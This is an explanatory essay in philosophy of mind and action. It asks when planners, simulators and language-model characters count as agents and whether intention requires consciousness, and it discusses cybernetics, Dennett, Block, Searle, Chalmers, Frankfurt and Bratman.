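# When a simulator or planner that pursues a goal counts as an agent, with or without consciousness

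## Simulators, planners and agents: the terms and the question

In both philosophy and computer science, the word "agent" commonly means a system that acts to achieve goals. People are the clearest example. Many computer programs search for the best route to some outcome, or write text in the voice of characters who want things, although nothing shows that the programs themselves want or feel anything. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such programs are agents, whether they can have intentions, and how far goal-directed behaviour alone settles either question.

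Take a program that simulates many possible futures, picks the one that best meets a target, and carries out its first step. The robot system V-JEPA 2-AC, which *V-JEPA 2* (2025) documents, works in this way. A person gives it a photograph of the result the person wants, such as a cup standing in a certain spot. One neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers) turns the photograph and the current camera picture into arrays of numbers. A second network predicts what the camera picture's array would become if the arm made a given sequence of movements. The program then scores each sequence by how far the predicted result lies from the goal:

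$$E(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,s,z)-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert_1$$

The *a*'s are the movements, *s* is the arm's current position, *z* is the encoded camera picture and *P* is the prediction network. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, so a lower score is better. In one set of tests the program looked only one movement ahead. It drew 800 candidate movements at random, centred the next draw on the best of them, and completed ten such rounds in 16 seconds. The arm then moved by at most about 13 centimetres, the camera took a new picture, and the search began again. Across two laboratories the arm picked up a cup and put it in its place in 80% of trials, but grasped a box in only 25%.

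Someone who knows all this can already work out how the arm will move, so calling the system an agent adds nothing to the account of the mechanism. It could still be a shorthand that saves effort. If the arm is trying to get the cup onto the mark, then it should follow the cup when somebody nudges it. Calling the system an agent could also be a claim about what is inside it, that some states of the program play the role that beliefs and desires play in a person. Or it could be a claim about standing, on which it would make sense to hold the system responsible, or to ask what it experiences when it drops the cup. The shorthand may be useful even if the program has no beliefs and no standing.

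### The terms

Simulation means using a rule to generate, step by step, how a process would unfold. A weather program does this when it computes tomorrow's storm from today's pressure and wind. The program is the simulator, and the storm on its map is simulated. A person generated by a simulator, such as a shopkeeper in a video game, is a simulated character.

A planner predicts the results of several courses of action and selects one, as a navigation app does when it compares three roads by arrival time. Meta, the technology company behind V-JEPA 2-AC, describes people as planners of this sort, with an internal simulator that lets them predict the outcome of an action before they choose it. Optimisation, a broader term, is the search for whatever scores best on some measure. Someone who turns a radio dial until the hiss is faintest is optimising, but does not need to predict anything. Training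 a neural network is also optimisation. It searches for better values of the network's adjustable numbers, and this search is different from any that the trained network may carry out when in use.

Goal-directed behaviour tends to bring about a particular outcome and adjusts when obstacles appear, as when a robot vacuum cleaner steers round a chair on its way back to the charging station. Behaviour can be more or less goal-directed, and a planner's can be less so than its design suggests. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) ran a planner of the V-JEPA kind on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks. In one test they replaced its learned predictor with the real simulator, so that every prediction was exact. The planner, which looked five steps ahead, succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away but only 41% when it was twenty steps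 away. The fault lay in the planner's score, which measures distance from the target. A useful detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping, first takes the arm further from the target and so gets a worse score. Strictly speaking, such a planner pursues a low score over the next few steps.

An intention is a state that commits a system to a course of action and guides its later planning and conduct. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister on Friday. She buys a ticket, turns down a dinner invitation, and does not reconsider the visit every morning. She may also have a desire to stay at home, but she has not committed to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman drew this distinction between intention and desire, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces its influence on computer science, where researchers built programs around beliefs, desires and intentions.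 The robot arm is hard to classify this way. Its goal picture persists from step to step, but it has very little that resembles a commitment to a way of reaching that goal, because after each movement the program restarts its search from a standard random distribution and no earlier decision narrows the options.

A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. When you stub your toe, for example, the pain you feel is more than the yelp and the hop. This report uses "consciousness" in this sense.

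A man who walks to the shop for milk is an "agent" on any account. The dispute is over which of his features make him one: that he changes his route to avoid roadworks, that he has a belief about where the milk is, that he intends to go, or that he has conscious experience.

### Two ways of training a network

Language models come into this dispute because of how developers train them. A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on existing text, adjusting the network's numerical parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. This lowers the average value of −log *p*(next token | text so far). The resulting base model writes by drawing a token from its own probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating, which makes it a simulator in the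 sense above. This procedure does not score the network on the effects its text has in the world.

Reinforcement learning scores outcomes. The model produces an answer or a series of actions, something rates the result (a program that checks whether the model's code runs, for instance), and training strengthens the outputs that led to higher reward. The model's own outputs determine what it meets next and how much reward follows, whereas in prediction training the text is fixed in advance. Developers commonly apply reinforcement learning to a base model, and according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) they use it to make language models better at multi-step planning and tool use. An argument about pure text predictors therefore needs a further step to cover a product trained in both ways.

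### Three questions that people run together

People who disagree about whether a system is an agent may disagree about which thing they are judging, what test it must pass, or whether that test requires consciousness.

The candidate agent in the robot arm's case could be the prediction network alone, which contains no goal. It learned from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, without rewards or any record of which attempts had succeeded. The candidate could also be the whole loop of prediction, scoring and movement, which has a goal as long as somebody supplies a picture of it, or the loop together with the people who supply the pictures. For the task of picking up a cup and placing it, the researchers gave the program three pictures: the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination, and the cup in place. The program worked towards each in turn, on a fixed timetable of 4, 10 and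 4 steps. So some of the arm's apparent grasp of means and ends came from the researchers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, includes a system called SuSIE in which an image-editing model generates the intermediate goal pictures instead, and a separate policy (a rule that maps observations to actions) pursues them.

With a language model, the main candidates for the agent are the simulator, a simulated character whose words the simulator generates, and the system together with the process that trained it. Writers on software already differ on what the agent is. In *AgentStepper* (2026), a coding agent consists of a program that runs the loop, a language model that suggests the next action, and tools. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, holds that an agent is above all its prompt, the written instructions that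 define its behaviour, and that the model processing the prompt is in principle interchangeable. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, counts as agents the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town whose characters run on a language model. The philosopher Christian List (2025) addresses the same problem for free will in *Can AI systems have free will?* He argues that free will would belong to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person has free will and a brain, considered as an organ, does not. Applied to agency, his argument rules out the hardware but leaves open whether the agent is the simulator or the character, since both are high-level descriptions of the same computation.

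The choice of test for agency is a separate question. For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system is an agent if people can usefully predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach he calls the intentional stance. List accepts successful explanation of this kind as evidence of agency but not as its definition, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability to drive. He defines beliefs as representations of what things are like and desires as representations of a state to be achieved, or as rankings of such states. Taken literally, these definitions make the robot arm's encoded camera picture something like a belief and its encoded goal picture something like a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a biological account of "minimal agency", on which a system must regulate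 its exchange with its surroundings and maintain itself through metabolism. Bacteria pass this test and the robot arm fails it, so people can disagree about which systems are agents while agreeing on all the facts about bacteria and robots.

A test for agency may or may not require consciousness. The standard theory of agency explains intentional action by the mental states that cause it, and does not require a person to deliberate consciously about those states. Much of driving a car, for example, happens without such deliberation. The theory leaves open whether something with no experience at all could have these states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of accounts of belief and desire would cover language agents, which are systems built on language models, and that it is doubtful whether dispositions to feel belong in the definitions. Someone who says a chatbot is not an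 agent because it feels nothing has taken a position on whether agency requires feeling, but has not yet shown that the chatbot cannot plan, lacks beliefs or falls short in any other way.

### What engineers and philosophers call an agent

Weber finds that AI engineering has not converged on its terminology, and adopts a minimal definition of an agent as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without access to tools. Weber also states that a language model can only produce text and cannot act, so calling something an agent in this sense does not imply that it acts. Other definitions are stricter. *DUCTILE* (2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) requires the system to perceive, keep track of its state, decide, act and adapt to feedback, which excludes single calls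 to a model and fixed scripts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also uses the loop as the deciding criterion, and so counts chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation systems as agents. None of these definitions addresses whether the goal is in any sense the system's own.

Philosophers usually define agency as the capacity to act, and by action they mean something intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes a very broad sense in which anything that causes a change acts on something, but that sense would count acids and avalanches as agents. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 peer-reviewed philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents. They aimed to cover both the technical term and the philosophical notion, because philosophers too may use "AI agent" as the current name for a kind of software without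 granting it agency. The two uses don't exactly follow the boundaries between academic departments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both the engineer's view of an agent as a tool that makes routine tasks easier and a tradition within computer science that gives programs beliefs, desires and intentions to model human thinking.

In 2025, Bent proposed criteria to make engineers' use of the word "agent" more consistent. Bent cites two papers on "agents" from the same conference. In one, the agents are language models linked together to make medical decisions, and in the other, they are programs that learn hide-and-seek by reinforcement learning. Bent sets three minimum requirements. The system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals by planning and acting over several steps, and those goals must adapt to the environment rather than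 being a fixed target for optimisation. It must also maintain a representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Systems that meet all three requirements are then graded on five further dimensions, including autonomy and learning. Simple chatbots and classifiers do not meet the requirements, but an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner does.

The second requirement is hard to apply. On a strict reading, V-JEPA 2-AC fails it, because all its planning minimises the distance to a picture that someone else has chosen. It probably fails the third as well, because it plans from the latest camera picture and keeps no record of earlier ones. Yet the vacuum cleaner, which has a single cleaning objective and a stored map, passes. Bent writes "agenticness" instead of "agency" to avoid that word's philosophical connotations. A system can meet all three requirements without settling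 whether it has agency in the philosophical sense.

Thought experiments can show whether the concept of an agent requires more than behaviour, and accounts of intention describe what else it might require. Arguments about how planners and simulators are built identify which part of a system could meet that requirement. Formal criteria let researchers calculate the result of a proposed test, and experiments on trained networks let them test whether real systems contain plans or goals. Surveys record when people attribute goals and feelings to a thing. These records help explain how people use the word "agent" but cannot establish that they use it correctly.

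## Thought experiments on whether goal-seeking behaviour is enough

One influential version of the claim that pursuing a goal is enough came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which had to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and Pickering traces the essay to this wartime work in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The three defined purpose by the outward course of behaviour and concluded that some machines have it. They did not discuss what makes something an agent, but if an agent is just a thing that pursues goals, their definition also determines which things are agents.

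### Purpose seen from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside an object's internal structure and looked only at its input (outside events that change the object) and its output (changes the object produces in its surroundings). They called behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy for it, and called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event.

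The test is whether a thing's behaviour tends towards a particular final condition. A clock fails because its hands do not move towards one, even though people design clocks for a purpose. A gun fails because someone can fire it at random just as well as at a target. A torpedo that steers by its target passes because its movement tends towards contact with the target.

The torpedo's behaviour is also "teleological", a word the three men reserved for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The gap between the present state and the goal determines the next output, and the output reduces the gap. *The Engineering of Purpose* illustrates the loop with a toilet cistern. When the water falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve. The incoming water then lifts the float until the valve closes. Each cause in this loop comes before its effect, so the loop doesn't depend on the future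 affecting the present, the idea that had made teleology disreputable among scientists.

Some purposeful behaviour has no feedback while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is over before any nerve signal could correct it. Other purposeful behaviour uses feedback, with or without prediction. An amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. The robot arm of the previous section belongs with the torpedo, because the arm's remaining distance from the goal guides each movement. Any other device with the same inputs and outputs would fall into the same class, even if it did not find its movements by searching through predictions as the arm does.

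The essay is less consistent about ignoring internal structure when it discusses people. It bases the concept of purpose on voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth, and the muscles follow without separate commands. The essay calls this purpose a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. A torpedo's outward behaviour resembles such an act, but a method that ignores internal structure cannot show that the torpedo has a purpose in this physiological sense.

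### Taylor's objections and the missing goal

The philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), objected to almost every part of the definition. He noted that the essay's definition of behaviour includes any change of an object relative to its surroundings, so a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also complained that the essay defines a goal in terms of "correlation" but never defines that word, and in ordinary usage even the two hands of a clock are correlated with each other. Finally, he doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo passes through many states, and an observer may pick out the collision as its goal only because he knows what navies want.

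Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, which includes a thought experiment quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*. A car follows a man along a road, plainly in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a driver. It is hard to see why the car's path would be good evidence of purpose with a driver inside but no evidence without one.

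The example is effective against anyone who denies purpose to machines merely because they are machines, but less effective as a defence of the definition. A driver might intend only to frighten the man and brake at the last moment, and until then the path would be the same. The path is therefore evidence of the purpose, but not proof of it.

Another difficulty arises when the goal object does not exist. Someone may search every drawer in the house for a passport that burned last year. The search clearly has a purpose, but there is no possible final condition in which the searcher stands in the right relation to the passport. Rosenblueth and colleagues also held that a system needs "signals from the goal" at some time to reach it, and there can be no signals from a passport that has burned. Israel Scheffler made this objection in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), using the case of a cat crouching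 in front of an empty mousehole.

A defender could answer that the search would have ended if the passport had been there, but not if the searcher had found an old letter. That seems right, and it saves a definition in terms of behaviour, but only if behaviour includes what the searcher would do in situations that never arise. Something about the searcher has to explain why one discovery would end the search and the other would not, and the obvious candidate is an internal state that specifies a passport. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* had already defined purpose in 1917 by an action's agreement with what the agent expects, and an expectation can exist without its object. After his opponents complained that he offered no account of his own, Taylor gave one in terms of belief and desire. He allowed that these could be tacit, as when a man whose chair collapses under him had believed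 that it would hold.

A planner can still pursue its goal when the object is missing because it stores its target. If somebody removed the cup from the table, the robot arm's program would go on scoring movements against the photograph of the cup where it should be. The missing object is therefore a problem for the 1943 definition as written, but not for the idea that a simple machine can have a goal.

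*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine that fires a laser at blue objects. An onlooker would naturally say its goal is to rid the world of blue. But in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, without effect, every time it enters. A system trying to reduce the amount of blue would have destroyed the projector. The goal the onlooker attributed to the robot was wrong, even though it fitted everything the robot did in ordinary rooms.

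### Marbles and pendulums

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whichever way someone pushes it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau uses this example against every definition of goal-directedness in terms of plasticity (reaching the same end from different starting points) and persistence (returning after a disturbance). The marble shows both, as does a pendulum that the wind keeps knocking about, but almost nobody thinks that either has a goal.

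Bedau considers several attempts to exclude such cases by adding a condition, most of them based on proposals by the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. One condition requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, but a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because gravity and the temperature of the room both affect its swing. Another requires two independent restoring forces, but a steel pendulum above a magnet has them. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well excludes too much. The kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90% respond to the blood without coordinating with each other, and Bedau considers that system clearly goal-directed.

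Finally, Nagel proposed that the balance of forces must come from the way the system is put together and not from laws of nature alone. The speed governor of a steam engine passes this test, since it stops regulating when someone disconnects it. But the marble passes too, because smashing the bowl stops it from returning to the bottom.

The 1943 essay can exclude the marble because it requires the object to supply its own energy. But this requirement excludes too much. The essay classes a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird controls energy that stays outside it, and it divides only active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. A buzzard riding a rising current towards a dead rabbit would therefore have no purpose unless it flapped its wings.

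Another response is that a system has a goal only relative to somebody's interest in it. Bedau objects that undiscovered organisms surely have goals although nobody takes an interest in them, and that caring whether the marble returns does not give the marble a goal. He thinks these accounts keep failing because they try to describe goals without mentioning value, and he looks to value for the missing condition. His counterexamples do not establish this diagnosis, because they show only that these particular conditions fail, not that every value-free condition must.

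### The intentional stance and the problem of too many agents

Dennett distinguishes an agent from a marble by how much an observer gains from attributing beliefs and desires to it. His standard example, from *Intentional Systems* (1971), is a chess computer. Using what Dennett calls the physical stance, someone could in principle predict the computer's next move from the physical state of its circuits. Using the design stance, a programmer could predict the move from the program, assuming the machine works as designed. An opponent can seldom do either, and uses the intentional stance instead. The opponent assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the position and the rules, then works out the best move and expects the computer to play it. This requires no information about what the computer is made of.

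The same procedure seems to work on a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20 degrees, "believes" that the room is colder, and so switches on the boiler. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, uses the thermostat to illustrate the design stance, because we can understand the device just by knowing what it is for. Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), counted it as a very simple case of a system with beliefs and saw no sharp line between the thermostat and a person. Some causal definitions of agency exclude it because, if someone replaced the boiler with a cooling unit, the thermostat would still switch the unit on in a cold room and make the room colder.

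If thermostats are agents, it is unclear which systems to exclude. Dennett raised this worry himself with the example of a lectern that "desires" to stay where it is and "believes" it is already in the best place. Attributing these states to the lectern predicts its behaviour perfectly. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in their framework that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial.

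Dennett answered that attributing beliefs and desires is justified only if it helps predict behaviour. It adds nothing to the prediction that the lectern will stay put, but with the chess computer it replaces an enormous calculation. He also argued that this gain is more than a convenience for observers with limited minds. Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle in a city could predict that certain particles would arrive at an opera house on Friday. But as Wong explains the argument, they would miss real patterns that allow much more compact generalisations, such as that people who love Handel buy tickets when the opera stages Handel. This pattern holds whether a Handel lover comes by bus or on foot, and whether she reads about the performance or hears of it from a friend.

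In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett made this more exact. Data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item. The description may contain errors and still capture a real pattern. A shorter description can exist without anyone having found it, so this answer avoids Bedau's objection about undiscovered organisms.

The intentional stance sets no boundary, though, so it is better at ranking systems than at sorting them into agents and non-agents. Attributing "belief" and "desire" to a thermostat compresses its behaviour a little, but stating its switching rule compresses it just as well. The intentional description is far more useful for the chess computer. The stance also does little to explain what produces the pattern of behaviour, and two further thought experiments exploit that gap.

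### Block's table and Searle's lawn

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its answers. Its programmers store every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side replies sensibly to the other. When a person types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. For an hour it can answer as sensibly as a person, but it does no reasoning. Block concluded that any intelligence it shows is that of its programmers.

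He was arguing against a behavioural definition of intelligence, but his case also applies to agency. Suppose we replace the robot arm's program with a table that lists the right movement for every combination of goal picture, camera picture and arm position. When somebody nudges the cup, the camera picture changes, a different row of the table applies, and the arm follows the cup. The new arm is as purposeful as the old one by the 1943 definition, and as predictable from the intentional stance, but it doesn't predict or compare anything. Anyone who thinks an agent must choose its actions based on their likely results has to deny that this arm is an agent.

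A common objection to Block's lookup table, which stores every sensible conversation, is that it could not exist. If a conversation is only a hundred words long and ten words would be sensible at each point, the table needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block accepted that the machine is impracticable but argued that this does not matter, because a definition of intelligence should hold for every possible case. Both points seem correct. The table refutes the claim that agency consists in behaviour, but not the claim that flexible behaviour over many unforeseen situations is strong evidence of something more than a table, since any real machine would run out of memory to store one.

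To fill in the table, its makers would also have had to work out which movement leads to the goal for each picture, so they compared outcomes before the arm was switched on. An observer would therefore find planning only by looking at the makers as well as the arm.

John Searle's objection applies however a device selects its outputs. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he contrasts three statements. "I am thirsty" ascribes to a person a real mental state that is about something, namely drinking, and Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. "My lawn is thirsty" figuratively describes grass that is short of water as if it wanted a drink, which is only as-if intentionality. A French sentence meaning "I am very thirsty" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Searle argues that if as-if intentionality were real, everything would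 have intentionality, including water flowing downhill, which behaves as if it were trying to find the easiest route to the bottom.

The water example makes the same point against a purely behavioural account as Bedau's marble. Searle also claims that computers, however sophisticated, are like the lawn or the sentence. If he is right, researchers who speak of AI systems doing things are speaking as people do when they say that detergent cleans stains or a scarecrow frightens birds, two of the comparisons Wong mentions on the sceptics' behalf.

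Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes a parallel distinction between original and derived agency, on which a machine's actions only extend its designer's agency, even when they surprise the designer. He points out that sceptical arguments generally have the same form: an original agent must have a certain property, no machine can have it, and so no machine is an original agent. Whether such an argument works depends on the property chosen. If the property is having goals that nobody else supplied, the robot arm lacks it, because people give it the photographs.

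Dennett attacked this distinction with a story in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). In it, you want to live to see the twenty-fifth century, so you build a robot to carry your frozen body there. Because you cannot foresee what it will meet, you design it to find energy, avoid danger, form its own plans and bargain with other robots. By the sceptic's reasoning, its purposes are only derived from yours. But natural selection built human beings as vehicles for their genes, so by the same reasoning human purposes are only derived too. Dennett accepts that consequence. Searle would reject the comparison, because he thinks intrinsic intentionality comes from what brains do, not from who or what designed them.

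The story shows that having a designer does not by itself disqualify a system from being an agent, since a person assembled atom by atom in a laboratory could presumably still act, but it does not show that the robot has whatever brains have. Searle gives no behavioural sign of intrinsic intentionality, and he could not, because as-if cases are by definition those in which a system behaves as if it had intentionality. He ties intrinsic intentionality closely to consciousness, so using his distinction to decide whether an agent must be conscious would assume an answer.

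### Simulated storms and simulated players

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, and asked why anyone should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. By the same reasoning, a program that simulates an agent would not thereby contain one.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the comparison works for some properties and fails for others. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2011), he defines an organisational invariant as a property that a system keeps through any change that preserves its causal organisation, meaning the pattern in which its parts affect one another. Anything that reproduces the organisation therefore has the property. For example, a simulation of a calculator adds numbers, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. Wetness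 is not an organisational invariant, because it depends on water, and neither is digestion. Chalmers argues that mental states such as beliefs are largely organisational invariants, because what makes something a belief is its causal role.

Whether a simulated agent is an agent depends on which account of agency is right. If an agent is a system that represents how things are and how they should be, and selects actions accordingly, then agency seems to be a matter of organisation, and a good enough simulation of an agent is an agent. If an agent must maintain itself through metabolism, as the biological account of minimal agency requires, a simulated bacterium is not an agent because it consumes no sugar, just as the simulated storm makes nobody wet. If agency requires Searle's intrinsic intentionality, which he takes to depend on the causal powers of brains, simulation does not supply it.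 The storm example shows that some simulated things are not real instances, but it cannot show whether simulated agents are.

Chalmers's reply applies only to simulations that reproduce the organisation of what they simulate, and many reproduce only the outward result. A film of a woman planning a robbery contains no planning. Block's table produces an intelligent person's conversation, but nothing in it corresponds to that person's reasoning. A shopkeeper in a video game who refuses to lower a price may be running a detailed model of bargaining or a single line of code that always returns "no". The reply would give a reason to call the shopkeeper an agent only in the first case.

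*Real Patterns* uses an example that clearly separates a simulated thing from its simulator. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Mathematicians have shown that suitable patterns of cells can carry out any computation, so Dennett imagines a huge pattern that plays chess. An observer who recognises it can predict what millions of cells will do by working out the best move. The rule that updates the grid doesn't favour good chess moves, and it would apply in the same way to a pattern that played badly or did nothing. If anything here is an agent, it is the chess player in the grid, not the program that applies the rule, even though every move the player makes consists of applications of that rule.

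Such a player acts only inside the simulation as long as nothing leaves the grid. Its moves change the simulated board, just as the game's shopkeeper changes only the contents of simulated shelves. If somebody connects the grid to a screen and plays against the pattern for money, its moves can cost that person real money, even though its internal organisation has not changed. On the organisational view, whether the pattern is an agent depends on that internal organisation, so the connections people give it change how far its actions reach without affecting its status as an agent.

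### How far to trust the verdicts

A counterexample to a definition of agency must fit the definition without being an agent. Careful argument can establish that a case fits, by showing that the marble is plastic and persistent or that the table-driven arm corrects its errors. Whether the thing is an agent is a matter of judgement, and people's judgements differ. McGregor and colleagues note that some authors accept even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others insist that such devices only behave as if they were. A defender of the 1943 definition can accept the marble too. According to Bedau, Nagel did not do so because nearly every process would then be goal-directed and the concept would no longer distinguish anything. This argument about what the concept is useful for is stronger than the feeling that marbles have no goals.

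People's judgements also change when they learn how a system works. Wong argues that people would surely stop calling a system an agent, even one that met strict behavioural criteria, if they found nothing inside it that plausibly supported the label. Most people react this way when they hear how Block's machine works. But Wong also warns that requiring a familiar architecture is a kind of chauvinism, since philosophers and physiologists have mostly drawn their requirements from human reasoning and animal nervous systems. A reader who refuses to call Block's lookup table an agent may be responding to the fact that it never compares outcomes, or only to how unlike a person it is, and the thought experiment does not separate these two reactions.

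## Whether intention and agency require consciousness

Block's lookup table and an intelligent person could produce the same hour of conversation. Anyone who counts only the person as an agent must point to something besides the conversation, and most philosophers of action point to its causes. On the standard theory of agency, a movement is an intentional action if it is caused in the right way by beliefs, desires and intentions that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will provide it. Suppose the light also alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of the theory count alerting him as something she does, though not intentionally, because it follows from something she did on purpose.

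### Beliefs and desires without feeling

This definition does not mention consciousness. "From the agent's point of view" means only in the light of what the agent believes and wants. Donald Davidson, who laid the groundwork for the theory, described a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. Davidson thought that the cook acts intentionally even if he is unaware of his reasons, as long as he would have reasoned that way had he been aware of them. Similarly, Bargh and colleagues (2001) reported that people in experiments who had just read words such as "succeed" did better at later puzzles without realising that they had taken on a goal, although psychologists have had trouble repeating many experiments of this kind.

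These examples suggest that someone can act intentionally without a conscious intention at the time. They do not show that something with no consciousness could do so, because the cook is conscious and could have called his reasons to mind. Few philosophers would accept that a person might do everything without a conscious intention, as the cook did when making the stew.

The standard theory explains agency in terms of beliefs and desires, so if nothing can believe or desire without feeling, the theory requires consciousness even though its wording does not mention it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain experiences, so a system with only the matching behaviour and reasoning would be a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems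 true.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief and desire do not require consciousness. Their test case is a character in the simulated town of Smallville. A text file gives the character the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. The program adds the character's observations to the file, and a language model turns the most relevant entries into a plan for the day. The character then invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the party. On one common view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the character had this disposition. On another, a desire is an inner representation that has content and causes behaviour, as the sentence stating the character's aim does.

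Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that they had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. That is plausible, but it does not show that belief can exist without consciousness. Someone can know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains hydrogen, even though water cannot exist without hydrogen.

### Guidance and minimal agency

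The standard theory has a different problem with the words "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and realises that he could rid himself of the weight and the danger by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken, and the man falls. A desire and a belief that gave the climber a reason to let go caused his hands to slacken, yet he did not let go on purpose. He may have been conscious of all of it, but he lacked control, so adding consciousness to the theory would not solve the problem.

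Harry Frankfurt's account of action in *The Problem of Action* (1978) is based on control. He called behaviour purposive if some mechanism would correct it when something interfered, even if the mechanism never has to do anything. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be happy with its speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car is still under his guidance because he would intervene if he had to. Purposive behaviour is action when the guidance is the agent's own. A mechanism regulates the widening of a person's pupils as the light fades, but the widening is not an action because the person does not guide it. Di Nucci (2013) defends Frankfurt's approach against causal theories in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*.

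Frankfurt drew the same line for spiders, between what a creature does and what merely happens to it. A spider that walks across a table moves its own legs. If a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider does not walk. According to *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, he held that we draw this same contrast for people. An account of action must therefore not rely on anything spiders lack, such as deliberating about reasons. The argument does not settle whether action requires consciousness, because nobody knows whether a spider feels anything as it walks.

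The robot arm of the first section corrects its course when somebody nudges the cup, so its movement is purposive in Frankfurt's sense. It is harder to say whether an agent guides that movement. The pupil is part of a person, and we can see that the person is not adjusting it. But the arm's loop of camera, prediction and movement is not part of any larger creature. One could conclude that the loop is the agent, since there is no other candidate, or that the arm has guidance without an agent. Frankfurt's account does not settle which is right, because applying it requires already knowing what the whole creature is.

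*Defining Agency* (2009), by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, gives a biological account of minimal agency, with three conditions for being a whole creature of the relevant kind. The system must have individuality, meaning that its own activity, rather than an observer's choice, marks it off from its surroundings. It must be a source of action, altering its exchange with its surroundings rather than just undergoing changes. And it must have its own norms, so that some outcomes are failures for the system itself. A bacterium builds and repairs its membrane, drives its own swimming, and dies if the swimming never brings it to food. With the robot arm, by contrast, an engineer decides whether the camera counts as part of the system, and a dropped cup is a failure only by the standard of a photograph that somebody supplied.

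None of these three conditions mentions consciousness, or even mental representation. Supporters of the standard theory can accept them as an account of a simpler kind of agency and still hold that intentional agency requires beliefs and desires.

### Bratman's account of intention

Davidson at first thought that an intention was just a suitable desire and belief. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that this leaves out commitment, which he explained by what an intention does in a person's later thinking. Take again the woman who has decided to visit her sister on Friday. Her decision settles whether she will go. Before it, the visit was one attractive option among several, and a stronger desire could have outweighed it. Afterwards, if nothing changes, she will simply go when Friday comes.

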